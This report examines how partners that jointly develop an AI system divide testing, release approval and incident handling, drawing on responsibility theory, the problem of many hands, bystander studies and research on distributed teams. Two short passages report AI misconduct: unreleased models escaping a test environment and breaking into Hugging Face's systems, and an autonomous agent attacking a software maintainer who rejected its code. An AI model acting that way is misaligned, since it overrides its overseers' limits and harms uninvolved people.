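# Accountability for Safety Work When Several Institutions Develop an AI System

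## Which tasks and duties are divided when institutions build AI together

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers) until the model performs well on a large body of data. Training a large model takes data, specialised chips, skilled staff and a lot of money. Few organisations have enough of all four, and many therefore share the work. Distributed development means building one AI system with the work split among organisations, sites or both. Partners who split development also have to split the safety work, settling who tests the system, who decides whether to release it and who deals with what goes wrong.

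In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 to map ties among about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers and cloud companies supply computing power, data firms collect and label examples, developers train models, and other firms turn the models into products. Many organisations do several of these things. The search started from 36 large developers and relied mainly on English-language pages, so the map is densest around those firms and misses private deals. Cen and colleagues write that joint production fragments responsibility, and give this as one reason for drawing the map, but they did not measure how the organisations divide their safety duties.

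### Five ways to split development

A single firm can spread development over several sites. The French cloud company OVHcloud did something close to this when it trained its small language model Olala mini on European supercomputers including Jupiter, MeluXina and Jean Zay, according to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*. The machines are in Germany, Luxembourg and France, and OVHcloud does not own them, but no partner shares the model. When two teams inside one firm disagree about a safety test, they can take the dispute to a manager above both of them. Separate organisations have no such manager, so they need to agree beforehand who decides.

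Two companies can also form a partnership. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Their joint statement, reprinted in Fox News' *Apple taps Google Gemini to power Apple Intelligence*, has two short paragraphs on capability, the Siri assistant and privacy, and does not specify who tests the models. FutureFive New Zealand's *Apple to build next AI models on Google Gemini cloud* (2026) noted that the companies did not describe how they would divide operations or govern the project. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple gave more technical detail in June, saying that the two firms develop the models together and that versions of them run on Apple's devices and on servers under its Private Cloud Compute system.

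A formal consortium has members, a coordinator and usually a grant agreement. In OpenEuroLLM, which the European Union co-funds, 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres are building open language models. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The consortium reported in *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that it had secured time on four large supercomputers but still needed more. This shortage matters for safety because testing and training share the same computing time. The consortium has also had to build software that lets members run the same evaluations on different centres' machines, which a firm with one data centre would not need.

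Volunteer collaborations have no legal entity. The best-known example is BigScience, whose volunteers released the language model BLOOM in 2022. Such a group generally cannot sign a contract or employ a tester in its own name, so individual members or their institutions have to do it.

Finally, a developer may hand over a finished model for others to adapt, without a joint project. An organisation that changes someone else's model and then uses or distributes it is a downstream modifier. It often does this by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. OpenEuroLLM released its first model this way. Its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, warns that the model has had no safety filtering, does not refuse any request, and needs further fine-tuning and safety measures before anyone deploys it as a chatbot. The consortium promised a further-trained version within weeks. Meanwhile,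 the licence lets anyone adapt the model without asking, and whoever does so takes on the safety work that the consortium has not done.

Real projects mix these forms. In March 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition in which it develops a base model jointly with the French company Mistral AI, other members contribute data and evaluations, and outside developers then specialise the result. Cursor, which makes programming tools, promised evaluation datasets. Under the legal notice attached to the announcement, the release and timing of product features "remains at the sole discretion of NVIDIA". Such notices are routine for listed companies, and the members' contracts may provide otherwise, but on the published terms a member can supply the tests and have no say over the release. The first model of the family will come out in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts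 new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*.

### Testing, release sign-off and incident handling

Testing is the search for what a system does wrong, or could help its users do wrong. It depends heavily on access, because a tester who can only type questions into the finished product learns less than one who can also examine the weights, the training data and earlier versions of the model. The expertise needed varies with the hazard. A security specialist can judge whether a model helps with break-ins, and only a Finnish speaker can judge its advice in Finnish. Testing also requires money for staff and machine time. Testers don't need much authority, but they do need the right to demand access and to report bad results to someone who will act on them.

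Release sign-off is the recorded decision by an authorised person or body that a model may be deployed or published. Authority matters most here, because the signature is a formality if the signatory cannot refuse and make the refusal hold. Some partners create a joint body for this purpose, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their safety board. The signatory also needs to see the unfavourable test results and have enough expertise to interpret them without relying on the people who want to release the model. Delaying a release costs money, and a signatory whose employer bears that cost has a reason to sign. For a model with published weights, the decision is close to final because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

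Incident handling includes receiving the first report of harm, diagnosing the fault, repairing it and notifying the people affected. The access this requires tends to be split between institutions. The firm that deploys a model has the users' complaints and the logs, while the firm that trained it has the records that might explain the fault. Someone must have the authority to switch the system off at short notice, and someone must pay for on-call staff and perhaps for compensation. Incidents can also begin before release. According to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models.

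### Four senses of "responsible"

People use "responsible" loosely to cover responsibility, accountability, authority and liability, which causes problems in a shared project. Responsibility, in the strict sense, is a duty to do a task or to see that it is done. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Authority is the recognised power to make binding decisions, such as stopping a release. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. A university laboratory that agrees to test a model takes on a responsibility. It may be accountable to a funder who can end its grant, but have no authority over the release and little of the liability if the product harms someone. The EU's AI Act puts many duties on the "provider", roughly the party that markets a model or system under its own name.

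Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, offer a more exact scheme based on the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, action, omission or consequence. They distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", which they adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

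| Sense | Meaning | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O, perhaps one of many | A was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for O |
| Role | A's position carries a task, a moral duty or a legal duty | No strict conditions; a fair duty is clear, suits the context, is achievable and does not clash with A's other duties |
| Legal liability | A faces punishment or must pay compensation for O | In negligence: A owed a duty of care and broke it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the duty's scope |
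| Moral | O is A's doing, and A may deserve blame for it | A caused O, could in practice have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; for blame, A also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care |

These senses of responsibility partly depend on one another. Causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, and a legal duty must exist before anyone can breach it, but neither condition is sufficient. An investigator who has found out whose job it was to maintain a sensor therefore still has to work out who is to blame. An employer can also be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault itself. AI systems can cause harm and have tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that they bear no legal or moral duties, so investigators must go on to examine the people and institutions around them.

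This scheme has no row for authority. It covers authority only through the conditions that an actor without the power to act otherwise is not morally responsible for the outcome, and that a duty is badly assigned if the actor lacks the means to perform it. Authority is worth keeping as a separate term for work across institutions, because the partners have often failed to settle who has the power to stop something.

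Porter and colleagues apply the scheme to a fictional accident at sea. A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees a collision coming, but the data link fails before the operator can act. The ship switches to its AI collision-avoidance system, which cannot classify the other vessel in time because salt has built up on the cameras, and several of that vessel's crew die. Six parties have legal duties: the communications provider, the operator, the shipowner, the shipbuilder, the sensor maker and the supplier of the AI. The operator has the task of avoiding the collision but cannot do so once the link fails. The owner could have prevented the accident by having the cameras cleaned, but the shipbuilder is the one who loses a product liability claim. Porter and colleagues add that a claimant may well pursue whoever maintained or made the cameras, because faults in an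 AI system are much harder to trace to a person, so who pays can depend on what a lawyer can prove.

The person assigned a safety task can take the blame for an accident even when others held much of the power to prevent it. In 2018 a test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's self-driving division had added its own automated driving system to a Volvo. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) tabulates the accident findings by party. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over when needed, was distracted. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system, done little to check whether its drivers were paying attention, and carried out only a limited risk analysis. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the family,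 so no court ruled on its civil liability. Ryan and colleagues do not excuse the driver, but they argue that earlier shortfalls at Uber had shifted more of the risk onto her.

### The RACI table

Project managers can record such divisions in a responsibility assignment matrix, or RACI table. Each row is a task and each column a person or organisation. R (responsible) marks whoever does the work, A (accountable) whoever answers for it, C (consulted) those who must give advice before the work is finished, and I (informed) those who are only told about it. By convention, each row has at least one R and exactly one A. For the task "check the training data for personal information", a data engineer might get the R, the head of the data team the A, a privacy lawyer the C and the press office the I.

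Ryan and colleagues work with diagrams instead of tables, but the faults they look for also apply well to RACI tables. A duty may be missing, duplicated, misassigned or overloaded. A missing duty shows up as a row without an A, and a duplicated one as a row with two. A column crowded with Rs suggests an overloaded party. Misassignment is harder to spot, because the table doesn't show whether the holder of an A can stop anything. The table also leaves out access and money, so a tester can have an R but no copy of the model. A C gives a partner the right to advise, which partners sometimes mistake for a veto.

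### An imaginary project with four parties

Suppose four organisations build a language model that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A university prepares the data and tests the model. A training company trains the model and keeps the weights. A public computing centre hosts the training on its machines. A deploying company puts the model into an app for pharmacy customers. This example is invented, but two Swiss universities and a national supercomputing centre did build the open model Apertus together.

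Each party has knowledge or powers the others lack. The university's researchers know the gaps in the data. Only the training company can change the original weights. The computing centre has the records of every training run and can suspend an account. The deploying company reads the complaints and can take the app offline. The four have agreed on who supplies what but have not yet filled in this table.

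| Task | University | Training company | Computing centre | Deploying company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | | | | |
| Test the trained model | | | | |
| Test the finished app | | | | |
| Approve or refuse release | | | | |
| Receive and investigate incident reports | | | | |
| Withdraw or repair the model | | | | |

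## Why shared work can leave nobody answerable

Suppose the four partners in the medicines project go ahead without filling in their table. The university tests the model and finds that it warns correctly about dangerous drug combinations, usually in the last sentence of an answer. The training company then compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, and its answers grow longer. The deploying company caps their length to suit a phone screen, which cuts off the last sentence. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks about taking ibuprofen, sees no warning and has a serious bleed. All four partners contributed to this, but none knew enough to foresee it.

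This is an example of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding anyone answerable for an outcome that many people contributed to. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, for government decisions that pass through many offices. People usually responded by blaming whoever was at the top or the institution as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging each official by what that person caused and chose.

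Helen Nissenbaum extended discussion of the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the four levels at which she found it. Often no single person at a software company makes all the development decisions. Within the company, separate groups write separate modules and build on outsiders' code. The finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them failed.

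The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, is a standard case. It massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

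### The argument in premises

Behind such cases lies a short argument:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they contributed to it, knew that it might follow and could have acted otherwise.
2. When many people share the work, it can happen that nobody meets all three conditions.
3. In those cases, nobody is to blame.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject or refine one of them. Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility include the three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the medicines case, nobody seems to meet all three. The university didn't know about the cap on length, and the deploying company didn't know where the warnings appeared. The training company knew neither fact. The computing centre could have suspended the training run but had no reason to.

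Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people accept such excuses too easily. A common one is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This moves the blame to a substitute, who could offer the same excuse, until nobody is left to blame. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, assuming no other act sufficient to cause the harm was present. If two partners had each shortened the answers enough to lose the warning, both would have caused the bleed, even though it would still have happened if only one of them had done so.

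Whether anyone can be held answerable also depends on how one describes the outcome. The explosion of a BP-operated drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Thompson points out that it may be impossible to find a person who caused all the environmental damage, but much easier to find people who neglected the usual precautions in drilling the well. Likewise, it may be unclear who caused the patient's bleed, but identifiable people released an app that nobody had tested as a whole.

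Role duties narrow the gap further, because failing to act can count as a contribution when the person had a duty to act. Thompson writes that an oil executive may have done less than the crew on the rig to bring about a disaster and still be one of its main causes through dereliction of duty. If the partners had entered "university" in the row for testing the finished app, the missing test would have been the university's failure. Because they left the row blank, critics can only appeal to a general duty not to endanger people, and Porter and colleagues admit that the extent of such duties can be unclear for AI.

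The knowledge condition excuses too many people, because ignorance can itself be negligent. On Thompson's view, it is enough that an executive should have known that mistakes such as skipped checks were likely, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly, even without foreseeing which crew would skip a check. Similarly, a company that shortens medical answers should expect to leave out something important. If the condition is "knew or should have known", far fewer cases remain in which nobody meets it.

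Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose which options they had. Thompson asks what they could realistically have done. For example, a small firm may be unable to change a supplier's model but still able to postpone its own launch.

Negligence may also lie in the design of the organisation. People who have the knowledge and power to correct a defective structure but don't can be responsible for the resulting harm, even when it is very large. In the medicines project, that would include whoever signed the agreement without assigning anyone to the final test. Thompson acknowledges that this responsibility can be hard to assign, because a structure is often the work of many people over many years, some of whom have left, and those who noticed the defect may have had no power to correct it. He therefore wants named people to monitor the structure from now on,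 which would do more to prevent the next failure than to settle who was to blame for the last one.

These replies defeat the argument in most cases, but not all. Thompson writes that the total blame individuals deserve for a disaster may still fall short of the harm. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that when many people are involved, they are also less likely to notice their own share. Investigators also sometimes choose not to look for individual blame. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no individuals as culpable, and one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have torn the commission apart. Thompson objects that this left later reformers unable to tell which posts needed changing.

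Somebody can be accountable for a harm even when nobody deserves blame for it. Cooper and colleagues note that an institution may choose someone to answer for a harm because of their position or ability to explain it, without finding anyone at fault. The partners could have agreed that the deploying company would explain any injury to the regulator, whoever caused it.

### Whether the group itself can be to blame

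Another reply to the argument is that the blame belongs to the group. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a strong version of this view in *Group Agency* (2011). They start from the fact that a group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three partners sit on a release board and agree that the model should be released only if it is accurate and has adequate safeguards.

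| Partner | Accurate enough? | Adequate safeguards? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training company | Yes | No | No |
| Deploying company | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each of the two conditions and lets the results decide, it releases a model that two of its three members think is unready. List and Pettit argue that a group with a settled way of forming such judgements can be an agent and be fit to bear responsibility in its own right.

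Thompson doubts that it matters much whether an organisation is a moral agent, because a court can fine it either way, and its members still feel the consequences and have to carry out the reforms. Holding only the organisation responsible makes every member equally guilty or excuses them all. Porter and colleagues accept institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their members, so it is unclear how an institution could carry blame that no member shares. In distributed development, the institutions involved also may not form a group agent together. A consortium with a board may qualify, but a cloud company and an app maker that have only accepted each other's standard terms have no shared way of deciding anything.

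### What computing and AI add

Nissenbaum named three barriers to accountability besides many hands. Developers dismiss errors as inevitable bugs, people blame the computer, and software firms claim ownership of their products but disclaim liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning, in which programs learn from data, raises all four barriers. One team chooses the task and the data, another selects and trains a model, and a third monitors it after release. Bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose among trained versions. Many teams also start from a model trained elsewhere, which is itself the product of many hands.

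Machine learning also makes the excuse about bugs more plausible, because even a well-built model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can attribute individual mistakes to the expected 6%. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they may call that a bug too, when the real cause is careless work or a change in the patients. This makes it harder to tell whether anyone was at fault, and if so, who. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

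Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, think that the usual picture of many people contributing within one organisation no longer fits. Modern products often rely on services that other companies continue to run and change. Even a home thermostat may depend on a national weather service, which depends on thermometers that others own. Usually nobody controls the whole chain, and those involved can change from one use to the next.

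Cobbe and colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a participant cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing of the rest. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know every use that customers will find for it, and customers usually can't inspect the model or its training. They conclude that in many cases nobody has enough knowledge and control of both production and use to assess the risks reliably. Large providers can also change or withdraw a service at will, and a small customer has little power to object.

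All three conditions for blame are therefore harder to establish, but the horizon isn't fixed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not hear of a risk: suppliers keep information to themselves, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not know that it created the risk; or the risk may appear only when several components interact. Suppliers choose secrecy, and a customer who buys a medical model without asking for test results can be negligent. The partners in a consortium have less excuse than strangers in a supply chain, since they know one another and can write disclosure into their agreement. Cobbe and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, and they did not measure how far real companies can see along their supply chains.

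### How engineers see their share of the job

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) provides evidence of what people in such chains think, based on interviews with 27 people who build AI. They included employees of eight companies (from small start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 staff), four researchers at three universities, and seven contributors to six open-source projects. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour. All but one of the participants were men.

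Widder and Nafus found that their participants readily agreed AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was a job for someone outside their own team. They connect this to modularity, which means splitting software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. A participant making general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer later turns the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components assumed that the next engineer would know about bias, and held the client who deploys the service ultimately responsible. The technical lead of a firm making virtual-reality products for defence clients worked much closer to the users, but was glad that programme managers dealt with them.

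Job descriptions reinforced the habit. One participant did no work on responsible AI because nobody had given him time for it. A researcher who regularly talked to customers said that engineers filled in the ethics assessment, although he might have had more to contribute. Some teams had contractors write their model cards, which document a model's uses and limits. Another participant learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he had been able to take part in it.

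There were exceptions. One engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system would flag them for resting. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition.

These interviews bear on the argument about blame because many of the engineers knew of possible harms, and some found ways to act, so they lacked a duty they recognised as their own more than they lacked knowledge or freedom. But 27 interviews with people recruited in this way can't show how common the attitude is. Widder and Nafus also didn't compare modular teams with others, and they mention profit as another influence, so modularity may be only part of the explanation.

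Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, count dispersed responsibility among the harms that AI supply chains introduce. These chains grew out of many separate deals with little overall planning, and Hopkins and colleagues think this has led participants to assume that they owe very little. They add that when developers train one model on another's output, investigators may be unable to trace a fault to its origin, because different sources can produce the same output. Their case is a stylised healthcare supply chain, so they give reasons to expect dispersed responsibility but do not measure how often it occurs.

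Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They analysed 15 papers, interviewed 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical experts, and derived 20 conditions under which accountability fails. One that emerged only from the interviews is that practitioners may not know which standards apply to them. The researchers then applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One such agent had attacked a volunteer software maintainer after the maintainer rejected its proposed code, and the agent's operator could not be identified.

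That score doesn't show how common the conditions are, since Nguyen and colleagues chose a case with a well-documented incident and did the scoring themselves. Their claim of impossibility also holds only while the arrangement stays as it is, and they accept that changing it can make accountability possible. The more moderate *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation using a system primarily responsible, while giving developers and others duties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. These criteria closely resemble the conditions for blame, but are used to divide duties before anything goes wrong.

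### When everyone waits for someone else

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to act less when others could act. Writers on AI, including Nguyen and colleagues, sometimes use the phrase for the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame after something goes wrong. Diffusion instead makes people less likely to step in beforehand. If two testers notice the same fault and each leaves it to the other, both knew and both could have acted, so it is clear who is to blame. In the medicines case, nobody saw the danger, so nobody was leaving it for others to deal with.

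John Darley and Bibb Latané reported the classic experiment in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They placed students in separate rooms for a discussion over an intercom, then played a recording in which a supposed participant seemed to have a seizure and asked for help. Some students believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

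| Listeners, including the participant | Participants | Sought help before the seizure ended | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, but each person's likelihood of helping fell steeply as the group grew. A victim isn't necessarily worse off with more listeners, though. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as for a lone listener.

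Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled more than 100 results in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011) and found that people were generally less likely to help when others were present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, and somebody was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

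Partners in an AI project may have only an ambiguous test result and no idea whether anyone else is looking into it. Their position is closer to that of Darley and Latané's participants, who sat in separate rooms, than to that of people in a street, who can see the danger and watch what others do. But these studies involved strangers in emergencies, not organisations with contracts and staff, so they give a reason to suspect that responsibility also diffuses in shared safety work but don't show by how much.

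### The volunteer's dilemma

Partners may also hold back because each expects another to do the work. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose n partners have all seen the same worrying test result. Any of them can investigate, but a partner that does so loses c. If at least one investigates, every partner gains b, which is larger than c. If none does, nobody gains. They decide at the same time and without conferring.

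In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every partner acts with the same probability, and none could do better by changing its behaviour. Let q be the chance that a given partner does nothing. A partner that acts gets b − c for certain. A partner that does nothing gets b unless the other n − 1 also do nothing, so it can expect b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). A partner will leave the choice to chance only if these amounts are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If investigating costs a fifth of what each partner stands to gain, the results are as follows.

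| Partners | Chance that a given partner acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

As the number of partners grows further, the chance that nobody acts approaches 0.20. Partners also waste effort, because two partners will both investigate 64% of the time, although one investigation would be enough.

People don't follow the formula closely. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith ran the game in a laboratory for *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer. The table is therefore better evidence of the incentive to wait than of how often a real project will neglect a test.

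The formula assumes that the partners are interchangeable and have to guess who will act. Neither assumption holds if they name one partner in advance to investigate. The named partner expects the others to stand back, so it gets b − c by investigating and nothing by waiting. The others gain b without investigating, so they have no reason to duplicate the work. In the four-partner case, the chance of neglect falls from 12% to zero. The same outcome was possible before, with any one of the partners volunteering, but they had no way to settle on which one.

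Making the named partner answer for a failure also changes the payoffs, because doing nothing now carries a penalty. This matters when the partners' costs and benefits differ. If a test costs the university 5 and is worth only 2 to it, the university will skip the test even with its name in the table, unless the others contribute more than 3 or the penalty exceeds 3. The model also assumes that anyone who tries to investigate can do so, but a university without a copy of the finished app cannot.

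## What studies of distributed teams have found

Unlike players in the volunteer's dilemma, partners in a real project can discuss and agree on who will do what, but reaching agreement takes effort. Coordination cost is the time and effort needed to fit together work done by different people or groups. Researchers have studied it for decades in university science and commercial software, but hardly at all in AI safety work.

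### Distance, time difference and institutional boundaries

Studies of distributed teams often mix up three kinds of separation. Physical distance stops colleagues from meeting by chance. A time difference shortens the hours in which they can get answers from each other. An institutional boundary means they have different employers, and therefore different managers, rules, computer systems and interests. A university and a company on the same street are separated by an institutional boundary but almost no distance. One firm's offices in London and Cape Town are far apart, but they keep similar hours and share a chief executive.

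In *Crossing spatial and temporal boundaries in globally distributed projects*, Cummings, Espinosa and Pickering (2009) could separate the effects of distance from those of time differences because everyone they surveyed worked for the same semiconductor firm. They asked 675 members of 108 projects about the colleagues they worked with, which gave 5,674 pairs of people. They counted slow replies, repeated requests for clarification and rework as delay. Delay was greatest between people in different countries, lower between people in different cities of one country, and lowest between people in the same city. It was also worse when two people's working days did not overlap.

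Cummings and colleagues found that web conferencing reduced delay between cities when working hours overlapped. They expected e-mail to reduce delay for pairs with no shared hours, but it helped only pairs with some overlap. They concluded that communication technology helps more with distance than with differences in working hours.

Even a small time difference can delay work between sites. In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, Herbsleb and Grinter (1999) studied a British and a German site of the telecoms company Lucent, in time zones one hour apart. The sites lost an hour of shared working time at one end of the day and another because they took lunch at different times. The Germans also tended to start and finish early, which reduced the overlap by another hour or two. Questions that colleagues at one site would have settled in minutes often waited until the next working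 day.

The chip company's staff shared an employer, so their answers can't show the added effect of working across institutions. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) lists some differences between universities, including their teaching calendars, software, and interpretations of the rules on human-subjects research and invention ownership. Partners in an AI project may similarly differ over who is allowed to hold the model weights or publish a bad test result.

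How people are distributed across sites also matters. Many projects have a headquarters and a few specialists elsewhere. According to the National Research Council, those specialists may have less status and power, and people at headquarters may not see what the specialists need. An even split can also cause problems. One study the Council cites found the most conflict and the least trust in teams made up of two groups in two places.

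In *Collaboration structure, communication media, and problems in scientific work teams*, Walsh and Maloney (2007) surveyed scientists in experimental biology, mathematics, physics and sociology, and distinguished problems of coordination from problems of culture and information security. Both kinds were more common in larger and more widely spread teams and where scientific competition was stronger. Culture and security problems were also more common where there was commercial involvement. Teams that made more use of e-mail reported fewer coordination problems but no fewer problems of culture and security. Better communication may therefore do little for partners who distrust each other or have secrets to protect.

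### The National Science Foundation projects

Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler carried out the best-known studies of research that crosses institutional boundaries. Their first, published in full in 2005 as *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries*, covered 62 collaborations that one US National Science Foundation programme supported in 1998 and 1999. According to its abstract, projects whose principal investigators (the researchers in charge) came from more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as the rest, but projects whose investigators came from more universities were significantly less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Bringing distant researchers together in person reduced this disadvantage only slightly.

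It is hard to tell whether the universities' separate rules or the distance between them caused the projects' problems. An earlier version of the study, *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2003), described projects with investigators from more universities as geographically dispersed. This measure would count two universities in one city as dispersed, but might not count two distant campuses of one university.

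The second, much larger study, *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007), examined 491 collaborations that the foundation had funded. The outcomes included producing new knowledge, creating tools and training students. Projects that did more to coordinate their work had better outcomes, especially when investigators divided responsibility for tasks and transferred knowledge to one another. Projects with more universities coordinated less and had fewer good outcomes.

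Cummings and Kiesler then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the relationship between two things runs through a third. To use invented numbers, suppose that each extra university is associated with 0.5 fewer good outcomes and two fewer coordination activities. Suppose also that, among projects with the same number of universities, each extra activity is associated with 0.2 more good outcomes. Coordination then accounts for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the 0.5 drop, which leaves 0.1 for everything else about having more universities.

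In the real data, teams spanning more universities tended to coordinate less, and this lack of coordination explained the negative relationship between the number of universities and outcomes. If the explanation is causal, working across universities does harm mostly by discouraging coordination, and partners who coordinate anyway should avoid much of that harm.

The analysis alone can't establish cause and effect. A project that is going well has more knowledge to pass around, so success could lead to coordination as well as result from it. A capable lead investigator might also produce both. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, later reviewed the research on science teams and graded each study by how well it could show causation. He put both of his own studies with Kiesler in the weakest of three categories. He reserved the strongest category for experiments, and no published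 study of science team size qualified.

How projects win grants also complicates the comparison. Cummings reports that when he and Kiesler compared proposals of similar rated quality, the funded ones had significantly more people and universities than the rejected ones. He takes this as a sign that large, multi-university teams start with an advantage. But if a proposal from five universities can win funding with a lower rating than a proposal from one, the funded five-university projects may do worse partly because they were weaker to begin with.

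Even so, the result on dividing responsibility is the closest this research comes to testing the RACI table. It suggests that the partners in the medicines project would benefit from completing theirs. The result on knowledge transfer suggests that a complete table would not be enough, because the university could have been listed beside the right test and still not have known that the deploying company cut answers short. Familiarity may also help. In *Who Collaborates Successfully?* (2008), Cummings and Kiesler found that researchers who had worked together before faced lower barriers to collaborating across distance and disciplines.

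### Larger teams and more institutions

Each additional team member can bring skills and effort but also has to keep in touch with the others. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four people make six pairs and 15 make 105. Three separate teams of five make only 30 pairs in total. Not every pair needs to talk, and a good division of labour reduces the number that do.

Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues (2013), in *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size*, compared the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects started with those five to nine years later. This design is stronger than a single survey because it accounts for how productive the researchers already were. Larger groups produced more than smaller ones, but each extra member added less as the members came from more institutions or more disciplines.

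Studies of published papers are more favourable to work across institutions. Adams, Black and colleagues (2005), in *Scientific teams and institutional collaborations*, found that the influence of US universities' research rose with collaboration between institutions. The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a review by an expert committee, concludes that teams crossing disciplines, organisations or long distances often achieve more than others.

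These findings could be consistent with the trouble that Cummings and Kiesler saw, because the favourable studies mostly count papers and citations, and a team can produce an influential paper after a badly run project. Some of the apparent benefit of collaborating across borders may also come from having more people. Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2014), in *Why and Wherefore of Increased Scientific Collaboration*, examined papers with at least one US author in particle physics, nanotechnology and biotechnology. In all three fields, international papers received fewer citations than domestic ones with the same number of authors.

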